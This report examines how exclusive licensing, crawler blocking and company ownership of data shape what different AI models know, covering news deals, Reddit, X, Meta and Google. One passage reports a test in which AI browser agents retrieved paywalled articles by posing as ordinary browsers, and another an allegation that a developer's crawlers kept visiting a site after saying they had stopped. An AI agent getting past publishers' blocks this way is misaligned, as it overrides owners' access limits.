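# Exclusive data ownership and what different AI models know

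## What a model knows and how data becomes exclusive

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on other people's writing. Its developer (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the largest) assembles a training corpus, which is the text, images or other data the model learns from. For years developers filled these corpora largely by copying the open web. Many owners of that material now object or want payment. Some license their content to one developer while suing another, some belong to a company that builds models, and others shut out every developer that has not paid.

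Such arrangements could leave each AI model knowing less than it would if all data were open, and they may also lead models to know different things from one another. These two effects are easy to confuse, and both can happen at once. When they do, someone who consults several models can recover some of what any one of them lacks.

### Training and retrieval

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Facts that recur in the training text leave a trace in the weights. Retrieval instead fetches documents when a user asks a question, so that the model can use them in its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the technique its usual name. It called the weights "parametric" memory and the searchable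 documents "non-parametric" memory, and showed that replacing the documents updates what the system can answer.

When a licence runs out, a developer can delete an article from a retrieval index the same day, but whatever the article contributed to the weights stays there until the developer retrains or retires the model.

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. It counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall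 25–33% without reasoning first. Wikipedia is open to every developer, so these results don't show how much models encode from closed archives. But they do show that a wrong answer does not prove a developer lacked a licence, since the developer may have had the data and the model may have failed to recall it.

Partly for this reason, retrieval helps even with documents the model has already trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens (word fragments). They then let the larger ones look up passages, either from text held back during training or from the training text itself. Looking up the training text gave 72–92% of the gain from looking up the held-back text. These models are small by current standards, and the share may well differ in larger ones. Still, the result suggests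 that permission to train on an article and permission to retrieve it are each worth paying for.

A licence can cover training, use in answers, or both. The New York Times sold Amazon both in 2025, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon can use summaries and short excerpts for real-time answers in products such as the Alexa voice assistant, and can train its models on Times text. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes such bundles as frequent. Owners can also license each use separately. The RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), a standard for machine-readable licence terms, has separate labels for training, use as input to an answer, and inclusion in an AI system's index. One of the RSL Collective's sample licences permits training for subscribers and prohibits use in answers. A publisher that fears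 losing readers to AI summaries might want those terms, while one that dislikes the permanence of training might permit only use in answers.

### Four routes to exclusivity

The simplest way to make data exclusive is an exclusive licence, a contract that lets one developer use the data and bars the owner from licensing it to rivals. This also seems to be the least used method. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, reviewed public information on AI content deals and found explicit exclusivity "extraordinarily rare".

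De facto exclusivity is more common: only one or a few developers can use the data because of price, blocking or legal risk, even though no contract excludes the others. Price alone can be enough. According to Radsch, the discussion site Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI. With two buyers, the data is not formally exclusive, but a university group or a young company is unlikely to become the third. Published prices could instead widen access. RSL lets an owner charge for each visit by an automated program, which might suit a small developer that could not negotiate a deal with the owner.

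Blocking can be technical or legal. A website can list unwanted crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. It can also block them at the network level. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, has begun to block AI crawlers by default. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, so for a time only Google's search engine had access. Terms of service and the threat of a copyright suit deter some developers more than others. Microsoft and Google can promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, as Radsch points out, but smaller developers typically cannot absorb that risk.

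Technical blocks don't always keep AI products out, though. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) describes a test of two web browsers with built-in AI agents, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Both retrieved the full text of a nine-thousand-word, subscriber-only article in the MIT Technology Review, while the same companies' ordinary chat products responded that the magazine had blocked them. The AI browsers look to a website like a person using Chrome, and the magazine's paywall only covered text that the page had already loaded. The browsers retrieved the article for a single user, and OpenAI says it does not train on pages that block its crawler, even when someone opens them in Atlas.

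The remaining route is vertical integration, in which the same owner controls a source of data and a developer of models that use it. Google owns YouTube, and xAI has the posts on X. Ownership alone doesn't make data exclusive, because a company could train on its own data and also sell it to everyone else. The owner must also refuse or restrict outside use, as Google does when it tells other companies that training on YouTube videos violates the site's terms.

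### Breadth, difference and combined coverage

Suppose, as an example, that there are 120 facts in the world. Sixty are in open sources, and each of three owners holds a different 20 of the rest. Three developers each build one model, which learns every fact its developer is free to use. Breadth is how much one model knows. Difference between models is how much their knowledge differs, and combined coverage is everything that at least one model knows.

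| Arrangement | Breadth of the three models | Facts two models share, out of all that the pair knows | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data is open | 120, 120, 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 |
| Each owner sells to a different model | 80, 80, 80 | 60 of 100 | 120 |
| One model buys everything | 120, 60, 60 | 60 of 120 if the pair includes the buyer, otherwise 60 of 60 | 120 |
| Owners withhold everything | 60, 60, 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 |

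When each owner sells to a different developer, every model loses a third of its breadth. A person can still get all 120 facts by asking all three models, but someone who uses only one loses access to 40 and probably doesn't know which ones.

Average breadth is also 80 when one developer buys everything, but all of the loss falls on users of the two models without licences, who miss half of what there is to know. Those two models are identical, so a user learns nothing more by consulting both.

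Withholding is the only one of the four arrangements that reduces combined coverage. Like full openness, it leaves the models exactly alike, so a researcher who measured only the difference between models would get zero in both the best case and the worst. This is the main reason to distinguish the three quantities.

The arithmetic is the same however the data becomes exclusive. Three owners that each train a model on their own data and keep others out produce the same row of the table as three exclusive licences. A price that only one developer can afford gives the same numbers as an exclusive contract with that developer.

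The example assumes a fixed stock of facts, which favours openness, because licence income might fund reporting that would not otherwise exist. If it did, the total would exceed 120 under some of the closed arrangements. The example also assumes that every fact is equally useful and that facts never spread beyond their owners, which is usually false for news.

### Measuring the diversity of answers

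A model's answers can be much narrower than its knowledge. Epistemic diversity is the range of distinct claims, explanations or viewpoints available from one model or a set of models. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures it as coverage, the share of all valid answers to a question that a system offers. In the paper's experiments, leading models asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes gave only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. Stronger prompting drew out some additional variety, so part of the narrowness came from the models' default behavior.

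Coverage ignores frequency. A model that gives one answer 97 times in a hundred and three others once each covers four answers, but most of its users will only ever see one. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore use Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists apply to species. They put 200 differently worded requests about a topic to a model, split the responses into single claims, and group claims that mean the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of all claims that falls in group $i$, then

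$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the distribution, and the exponential converts it to a number of claims. Four equally common claims have an entropy of ln 4, so D is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.94 and D is about 2.6, so the four claims are about as varied as 2.6 equally common ones.

D also doubles when the variety doubles, which makes it useful for sets of models. If two models each make four equally frequent claims about a topic, a pool with equal numbers of claims from each has a D of 8 when the models have no claims in common and 4 when they make the same ones. An exclusive deal could therefore lower D for each model and raise it for the pair.

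Larger samples tend to score higher because rare claims take a long time to turn up. Wright and colleagues correct for this by trimming every sample to the same estimated completeness before comparing models. The formula also doesn't test whether claims are true, so a model that makes things up can score very well.

### How facts escape the texts that carry them

Copyright protects an article's wording but generally not its facts. Rival outlets can report the same events in their own words, and they do so quickly. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019) traced everything that French news media published online in 2013 and found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes. In a working-paper version, Cagé and colleagues classed only 33% of the online content as original.

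The same thing happens in retrieval. When CJR's testers asked the Atlas browser to summarise an article from the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, it avoided the Times and drew on the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. For an article in PCMag, whose owner is also suing, it assembled a summary from tweets, syndicated copies and citations elsewhere. CJR's earlier test, *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), found ChatGPT citing a site that had plagiarised an entire Times investigation about an endangered whale. In these cases the user gets much of the information but can be less sure where it came from.

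The contents of a book often spread to other sources. *Speak, Memory* (2023), an investigation of which books OpenAI's models had memorised, found that randomly chosen passages from copyrighted novels often appear on the open web as short quotations, and that study guides summarise whole books chapter by chapter. OpenAI has made a similar point, arguing that the Times articles its models reproduced were old ones that had spread to several other websites. OpenAI made this argument as a defendant, but the mechanism is plausible.

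An experiment by Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, bears on whether a model can learn a fact from such scraps, although their main question was whether a model that learns a fact in one language can recall it in another. They invented 2,048 facts (one concerns a company that sells silver-plated bicycles) and had another model write hundreds of short, varied texts that state or imply each one: forum replies, advertisements, news items. They mixed these into the training corpus of a model with 360 million weights, then tested it on multiple-choice questions that were not in the corpus. In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%. Most of the rise came within the first 300 exposures and the curve flattened at around 1,000, so no single text was necessary.

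*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. A scoop that fifty outlets rewrite will probably get into every model's weights, but a detail from a local court report that only one blog mentions may not. A model could still find that blog through retrieval.

Language is another barrier. Gaber and colleagues trained the small model on English and Arabic together. When they asked it questions in one language, a mention in the other language was worth less than 1% of a mention in the same language. The figure was about 6% for a model with 7 billion weights. Much larger models may do better, but English coverage could be a poor substitute for a closed Arabic archive.

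Suppose half of each owner's 20 facts in the example escape to the open web through other people's writing, often enough for every model to learn them. The open stock grows from 60 to 90. If the owners then withhold their texts, each model knows 90 facts instead of the 60 it would know without escape. If each owner sells to a different developer, each model knows 100, and any two share 90 of the 110 they know between them. Escape therefore reduces both the loss of breadth and the difference between models. Models can still learn the other 30 facts, which nobody repeats, only from their owners.

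## What records of licensing deals and crawler blocks show

If a fact appears only in its owner's text, it reaches a model only if the developer can use that text, so it matters how many developers each owner sells to. Most sales are private, so researchers and journalists count the ones that become public, and their totals depend on what they include. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of content licences at about 280 in April 2026. Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, had logged 99 by September, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026).

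### How many deals are exclusive

In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) marked each deal they examined as exclusive or not. They found the deals, which date from 2020 to 2025, in public announcements, company filings and press reports. A diagram in the paper covers 78 deals, and a table describes 24 in detail, including the price and whether the original creators get a share. They call the result "incomplete but representative", but it is hard to check whether it is representative, because companies have more reason to publicise a large deal with a famous newspaper than a small one with a trade journal.

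Three of the 24 entries are marked exclusive. One is OpenAI's 2024 licensing deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the Times of London, for more than $250 million over five years. The other two are corporate purchases: a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Salesforce's takeover of the software company Informatica. Three more entries aren't licences either (free web crawls, a legal settlement, and a company that hires experts to write new data). That leaves 19 licences, of which only the News Corp deal is marked exclusive.

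News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was probably not exclusive. Their joint announcement, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (OpenAI, 2024), does not mention exclusivity. The deal gives OpenAI current and archived articles, with permission to display them in answers and use them "to enhance its products". In March 2026, with three years of that contract still to run, News Corp licensed much of the same material to Meta. Both companies confirmed the Meta deal, which covers training as well as answers, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. By August, News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, was in "advanced discussions" with several more companies (Katz, 2026, *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*).

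OpenAI's contract did not stop a direct competitor from training on the Wall Street Journal. It could still include narrower exclusive rights, such as rights that last less than two years or cover only one kind of use.

The coding matters because Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite this deal as their example of exclusivity commanding a higher price. OpenAI pays about $50 million a year. Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year for the American and British content alone, knowing that OpenAI already had it. If the 2024 price included a large premium for exclusivity, a later buyer without exclusivity should have paid noticeably less. (Prices for news may have risen in between, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

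Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer at the firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes the same pattern as Radsch's review. He said in Digiday's *News Corp explores multi-LLM licensing playbook* that "the default expectation" is a non-exclusive deal, because publishers want several buyers and developers don't want to be limited to one publisher. The second reason seems weaker, since a developer could in principle buy exclusive rights from many publishers, though it would have to pay each of them enough to give up every other customer.

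### Owners with several buyers

A second sale to a competing developer shows that the first contract didn't prevent it, which is better evidence than the lack of any mention of exclusivity. The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, has made at least five such sales. OpenAI signed a two-year deal for older AP stories in 2023, and in 2025 Google began taking a live AP feed for its Gemini assistant, according to Engadget's *Google brings real-time information from The Associated Press to Gemini*. The agency then joined Microsoft's pay-per-use content marketplace, according to Digiday. In 2026 OpenAI made another deal, for AP election data through 2029, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI, AP Political Data-Licensing Deal Signals Possible New Service*.

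Anthropic became the fourth developer just before the American midterms of November 2026. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an Adweek report based on two unnamed people. On election night, Anthropic's assistant Claude answered questions about the latest polling with data credited to the AP. Adweek's report does not mention race calls, results or the archive, so the licence appears to cover only retrieval and may be small. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic now both pay the AP for election material, which broadens each company's answers and makes them more alike.

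CNN signed licensing deals with Meta in December 2025 and Google in October 2026. Condé Nast, the owner of Vogue and the New Yorker, signed with OpenAI in 2024, with Amazon for a shopping assistant in 2025, and then with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Images are licensed even more widely. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, Open Data Labs' online companion to the table by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, lists seven developers that bought from the image library Shutterstock, and the table itself adds Google. The online list needs some care because it prices two unrelated licences at "$450M ARR", which is the annual revenue of Mercor, a different company in the table.

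| Owner | AI developers with a reported deal | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Archive for training (OpenAI), live data for answers (Google, Anthropic) |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Answers and training (Meta), answers and product improvement (OpenAI) |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon, Meta | Shopping answers (Amazon), others unclear |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Incorporation into the Llama model (Meta), unclear (Google) |
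| Le Monde | OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta | Unclear |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google, LG, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reka | Training |

Disney and OpenAI agreed on a fixed exclusive period in their three-year licence of December 2025, which was to let people generate videos of more than 200 Disney characters with Sora, OpenAI's video model. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that the licence would be exclusive for roughly the first year. Before that year was over, in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped a planned $1 billion investment. The deal covered which characters a model may draw, so it would have made OpenAI's product different from its rivals' without much changing what any model knows.

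### Selling to some developers and suing others

Reddit has two known buyers for its data, Google and OpenAI, and has sued other companies. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record that Google pays $60 million a year for recurring, non-exclusive access, for both search and training. Radsch gives the same figure for OpenAI, but it is less certain because Open Data Labs lists that price as undisclosed and says the deal includes an advertising partnership.

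In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. In October Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping companies, alleging that they collected its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit itself. If so, Google's licence gave unlicensed developers a way to get the posts, because they can copy them from the results Google shows to searchers.

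Google and OpenAI can benefit from these suits without exclusive contracts. Both can use the posts, which broadens what their models know and makes the models more alike, at least on the subjects people discuss there. A developer that obeys the blocks and fears a lawsuit has to do without the posts, so the main difference is between the two licensees and everyone else.

The New York Times has so far taken a similar approach with one developer, Amazon. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the deal is non-exclusive, pays the Times $20–25 million a year, and covers training and answers, including content from its cooking site and The Athletic, its sports site. Kelly also lists an earlier $100 million arrangement between the Times and Google. The Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Amazon therefore has permission that several of its largest competitors lack, although no contract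 is known to exclude them.

The advantage of de facto exclusivity can disappear quickly. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google. Kelly expects the Times to settle with OpenAI too, before OpenAI lists on the stock market. A lawsuit can be a long negotiation over price, in which case exclusivity may last only until the parties agree.

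### From training to answers

Kelly thinks deals are moving towards retrieval. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of announced deals in 2024 included training, while by September 2026 training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. Some of that fall could come from the change in wording, since a contract can include training without emphasising it.

The list by Open Data Labs shows a rather different history. Of the 32 entries labeled by use, 24 are for retrieval only, seven are for training only and one is for both. The retrieval-only entries are all news, and the training-only entries are all Shutterstock images and video. Nearly all of the retrieval deals date from 2024, the year Kelly found training dominant.

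Much of the disagreement comes from how to count Perplexity's deals. Perplexity signed news sites in groups and accounts for 18 of the 24. Retrieval was already ahead in 2024 if each site counts as a separate deal. Counting Perplexity's programme as one deal makes Kelly's version plausible, especially since many of OpenAI's early contracts have no label in the list.

The terms of newer contracts offer some independent support for a shift. Digiday described a general move in late 2025 from lump sums towards payment by use, as publishers realised how much AI products depend on fresh reporting. Tobitt notes that Reach, which owns the British newspapers the Mirror and the Express, signed a usage-based deal in 2026 for Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant. But AI companies still license content for training. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) reports that people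 familiar with the deal told the Wall Street Journal that Meta may retrieve new stories and train on other material such as archives. This split makes sense because recent news is most useful when retrieved for an answer, while archives are most useful for training.

It is often hard to tell which use a developer has bought. When CNN (2026) announced its deal with Google in October, it promised Google only "enhanced content rights". BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026) reported that these rights let Google develop new AI features, while Katz's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* (2026) described the deal as letting Google's AI train on CNN's content. More than 400 publications now belong to the Google programme. If their contracts allow training, Google has bought a large addition to what its models can learn; otherwise, the addition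 is to what its products can look up.

If AI products relied more on retrieval, the differences between them would be less permanent, because a developer can add or drop a retrieval source in a day.

### One publisher per country and payment in credits

OpenAI's deals outside the English-speaking world raise a separate concern, that a developer will sign one publisher in each country and leave out the others. The records partly support this. Open Data Labs lists one news publisher for OpenAI in each of Germany (Axel Springer), France (Le Monde) and Spain (Prisa), and OpenAI also has a deal with one in Brazil (Folha). In the United States, however, OpenAI has signed the AP, News Corp, Axios, The Atlantic, Vox, Time, Condé Nast and Hearst, among others. Language may explain part of the difference, because a company that earns most of its money in English has less reason to license a second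 Spanish newspaper.

These publishers also sell to developers other than OpenAI: Le Monde to Perplexity and Meta, Prisa to Perplexity, and Axel Springer to Microsoft. So the deals shut out other publishers more than they shut out other developers. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* warns that such deals could shrink media diversity by squeezing out publishers without one. A person who consults three assistants gets less from them if all three rely on Le Monde for licensed French news than if each licenses a different newspaper. But the French developer Mistral chose a different source, licensing stories from the news agency AFP.

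Payment in credits could tie publishers to developers less visibly. OpenAI pays part of News Corp's fee in credits for its services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that publishers then build those services into their operations, which makes changing supplier expensive. Tobitt finds that deals commonly let publishers use AI tools. In a related arrangement, Google agreed in April 2024 to pay News Corp $5–6 million a year to develop AI content and products, according to Patel's *As Tech Firms Prioritize AI in News Dealings, Other Deals Get Cut*.

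The argument about switching costs is reasonable, but it concerns the publisher as a customer. News Corp could run its newsroom tools on OpenAI's models and still sell its articles to Meta, as it was free to do by 2026. Credits would affect what models know only if depending on one developer made a publisher reluctant to license to another, and the largest known example so far suggests otherwise.

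### Collective licensing

A small newspaper has little to offer a developer on its own, and a small developer can't negotiate with thousands of newspapers. Collective licences could help both by offering many owners' material under common terms. Owners have been quicker to set up organisations to sell these licences than to earn income from them.

Kelly divides publishers into large ones with lawyers, small ones that mostly want people to find them, and a middle group with neither advantage. The RSL Collective is one attempt to help that group. ProRata, a company with its own AI search engine, promises to share half of its subscription revenue with the publishers whose work it uses, and has signed the Financial Times, The Atlantic and Fortune, among others. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid them. Microsoft's marketplace has a clearer source of money, since it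 opened with Microsoft's own Copilot assistant as its only buyer. A smaller developer gains from it only if Microsoft admits other buyers on similar terms.

Publishers also organise against the use of journalism without permission. One coalition that opposes it, SPUR, has more than 80 members in over 20 countries. The New York Times, AFP and The Economist joined in October 2026, according to InternetUA's *CNN і Google уклали угоду щодо ШІ в журналістиці* (2026). In Denmark, DPCMO, a collective body for media companies, is among those suing OpenAI. If a collective wins a licence open to every developer, models would become broader and more alike. If it wins only a high price, the big developers will pay it and the rest will fall further behind. If it fails to agree on anything, its members' articles could be missing from every model whose developer obeys the rules.

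### Crawler blocking

Most websites will never have a licensing deal, so blocking crawlers matters more for them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured this blocking by auditing 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The audit covered each site's robots.txt file and terms of service, and used archived copies to trace how the rules had changed.

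In the year to spring 2024, new robots.txt rules closed about 5% of all the text in C4 to AI crawlers. For the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A developer that follows only robots.txt therefore loses a small part of the corpus, while a more cautious one that follows the terms of service loses nearly half.

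C4 dates from a 2019 crawl, and the new rules did not erase existing copies. A developer with old crawls can keep training on them, but the blocks cut off later articles and corrections. This probably favours established developers over new ones, especially when the old crawls are private. Sites also blocked OpenAI's crawler more often than its competitors' crawlers, so the blocks did not limit every model's training data equally.

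A later study, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. It found that 60% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites listed 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one. The gap had grown since September 2023, when only 23% of the reputable sites disallowed any AI crawler. This is unsurprising, since the sites that spend the most on reporting have the most to protect. But it means that a developer who respects robots.txt and licenses no content gets a smaller and less reliable selection of news.

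Publishers can also use blocking to get paid. Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc., told investors in November 2025 that blocking AI crawlers that summer had "brought almost everyone to the table", according to Digiday. He had reason to sound confident to them, but People Inc. did sign what it has called an "all-you-can-eat" deal with Meta the next month. Anthropic had no such deals, and Ehsan notes that publishers kept blocking its crawlers.

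A licensed developer may receive a publisher's articles through a private feed even while the publisher's robots.txt file forbids its crawler, so a measurement of robots.txt files can't show which developers have lost access to them.

### What secret contracts hide

Some large deals become public almost by accident. Condé Nast's agreement with Meta is known because Condé Nast's departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, mentioned it at a company meeting of about 5,000 people, and two people told Davies. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026), a newsletter, lists a report that the European publisher Mediahuis made a secret €40 million deal with Google. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis has disclosed another buyer without naming it, and Oxford University Press has confirmed only that it works with companies developing language models.

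When records show only one buyer, the data may be more or less exclusive than it appears. The owner may have other, secret customers, which would make models more alike than they seem, or the contract may contain an exclusivity clause that neither party has mentioned. Even well-reported deals rarely reveal how long a developer may keep a model trained on the material, or whether the owner promised not to license it to competitors for a particular use.

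The evidence against widespread exclusivity is strongest for famous news publishers, whose sales to multiple buyers are public, and weaker for specialist archives. Open Data Labs lists a multiyear deal between the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine and OpenEvidence, a medical AI company that retrieves the journal's articles to answer doctors' questions. It lists no other buyer for the journal, but this doesn't establish whether the contract is exclusive. Exclusivity would matter more for the journal than for election news, because fewer outlets repeat the details of a clinical trial.

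## Companies that own both the data and the model

A company that trains a model on its own data doesn't need to buy a licence, so there is usually no deal to count. Outsiders learn about these companies mostly from terms of service, court records and statements to investors, which show fairly well what data a company holds and who can't access it.

| Owner | Data | Use in its own AI | Limits on others |
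|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Posts on X | Training and live search | Developer terms ban training |
| Meta | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Training | Log-in walls, terms against automated collection |
| Google | YouTube videos | Training | Terms ban scraping, and training needs the creator's permission |
| Google | Search queries and clicks | Finding pages for AI answers | Google keeps the records private, though regulators have ordered some sharing |
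| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw's notes on court decisions | Legal research assistant | Refusal to license to a competitor, copyright suit |

No published test appears to show that owning data has given any of these companies' models more knowledge. A company may not train on the data it owns. Even if it does, its filters may discard most of the data, the model may not retain the rest, and rivals' models may learn the same facts from other people's writing. A convincing test would require training one version of a model with the owned data and one without it, then asking rivals' models the questions that only the first version could answer. Only the owner can do this training, and it has little reason to publish the result.

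### X and xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the social network X in March 2025 in a share deal that valued X at $33 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI trains its assistant, Grok, on public X posts unless users switch this off, and Grok can search posts as they appear.

About ten weeks after the first merger, X changed its developer agreement to forbid using its content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". The previous November, X's privacy policy had begun to allow outside "collaborators" to train on posts. X seems to have been preparing to sell its data, but it closed access once it shared an owner with a model developer. This looks like foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input they need, or raising its price, so that they compete less well. But X could also want to negotiate each sale separately, since it can still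 make an exception for a developer that pays enough.

Although the ban stops developers from training models on X posts, they can pay for access to Grok with X search included and build products that look up those posts. Anyone willing to use Grok can still reach the posts, so the combined coverage of AI models need not fall much. Someone who uses only another assistant gets just the posts that the press has quoted.

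X's legal control over posts is weaker than its terms suggest, because users own the copyright in what they write. In May 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells public web data. Alsup reasoned that X could not use state law to give itself something like a copyright in other people's posts. X is also limited in how it can use posts to train its own models. After the Irish data protection regulator took it to court, X agreed in August 2024 not to train Grok on posts it had collected from European users since May.

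### Facebook and Instagram

Meta has much more data. In February 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Facebook and Instagram held hundreds of billions of public images and tens of billions of public videos. Meta estimated that this was more than Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build their training datasets. Zuckerberg was promoting the company, and much of any such collection is repetitive or interests only the friends of the people who posted it.

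Meta's language models offer a rough before-and-after comparison. The 2024 documentation for Llama 3 states that its training data included no Meta user data. The documentation for Llama 4, released a year later, lists public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. But Meta also changed the architecture, the size of the training corpus and much else, so no one can attribute a difference in knowledge to the posts. Llama 4 disappointed many developers, which suggests that a huge supply of exclusive posts doesn't guarantee a better model.

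To keep others from collecting its data, Meta forbids automated collection in its terms and requires an account to view some pages. The account requirement is probably the better protection, because in January 2024 another federal judge in California, Edward Chen, ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out.

### Google's videos and search records

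YouTube is Google's nearest equivalent to X. It bars rival developers from training on its videos, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it requires anyone who uploads a video to let Google use it. Since December 2024 creators have been able to give named outside companies permission to train on their videos, but the setting is off by default, and YouTube's terms still bar those companies from scraping the site. According to Singh and Scott Morton's forthcoming law review article, *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, creators have no equivalent way to refuse Google permission.

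The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, despite the policy. If so, GPT-4 could learn what people said in the videos but not what the videos showed. Google's advantage is therefore likely to be greater in video models than in knowledge of facts that people say aloud.

Google also records what people type into its search engine and which results they click. These records help a system judge which page answers a question, so they affect retrieval more than the knowledge in a model's weights. Singh and Scott Morton also describe Google's "Personal Intelligence" feature, which lets Gemini use a person's own Gmail and Photos. This can make answers much more useful to that person, but it doesn't add to the public knowledge the assistant offers.

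### The cost of refusing Google

Google has unusually good access to data it doesn't own, because publishers depend on its search engine for readers. Google uses the pages its crawler, Googlebot, collects for the search index in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to stay out of the summaries also disappears from search. The publisher could instead suppress all previews of its text, but then its search results look less inviting.

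In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, a label that sites can put in robots.txt to refuse AI training. According to Singh and Scott Morton, testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google later revealed that the label did not cover AI Overviews. Google applied the label to its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and considered AI Overviews the work of its search division. Internal documents listed other options, including one that would have let publishers refuse AI training and remain fully in search. Google chose none of them and planned to "silently update" its policy.

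One of those documents shows that honouring opt-outs would have removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in a corpus. Singh and Scott Morton infer that half of publishers had opted out, but this doesn't follow, because a few large sites can account for many tokens. The corpus also seems too small to be all of Google's training data. Llama 3, from the same period, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the document may describe only a collection for search.

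Fear of losing search traffic made even the limited opt-out less popular. A Reuters Institute study from February 2024, which the article cites, found that 79% of top American news organisations blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% used Google-Extended. At least 43% therefore closed their sites to OpenAI while leaving them open for Google to train on. Google thus gained something close to de facto exclusivity at those sites for nothing. (Some publishers may simply have thought of ChatGPT first, since it was better known.)

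### The monopsony argument

Fiona Scott Morton, a former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and her Yale colleague Madhavi Singh argue that Google's treatment of publishers breaks American antitrust law. Their case rests on monopsony, in which a buyer has the kind of power over sellers that a monopolist has over customers.

In Singh and Scott Morton's account, publishers supply pages for Google's search index, and Google sends them visitors in return. No other search engine can send comparable traffic, so Google can ask for more without giving more. It now also takes material for training and for AI answers, while sending publishers fewer visitors. A Pew Research Center study they cite found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one.

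They classify this as illegal tying because publishers need a place in search, and Google offers it only if they also supply AI rights to their pages. As evidence that search and AI rights are separate, they point out that OpenAI, Amazon and others buy AI rights alone, and that for years Google itself used the pages only for search. They argue that the arrangement also hurts smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, which can't get pages on such good terms.

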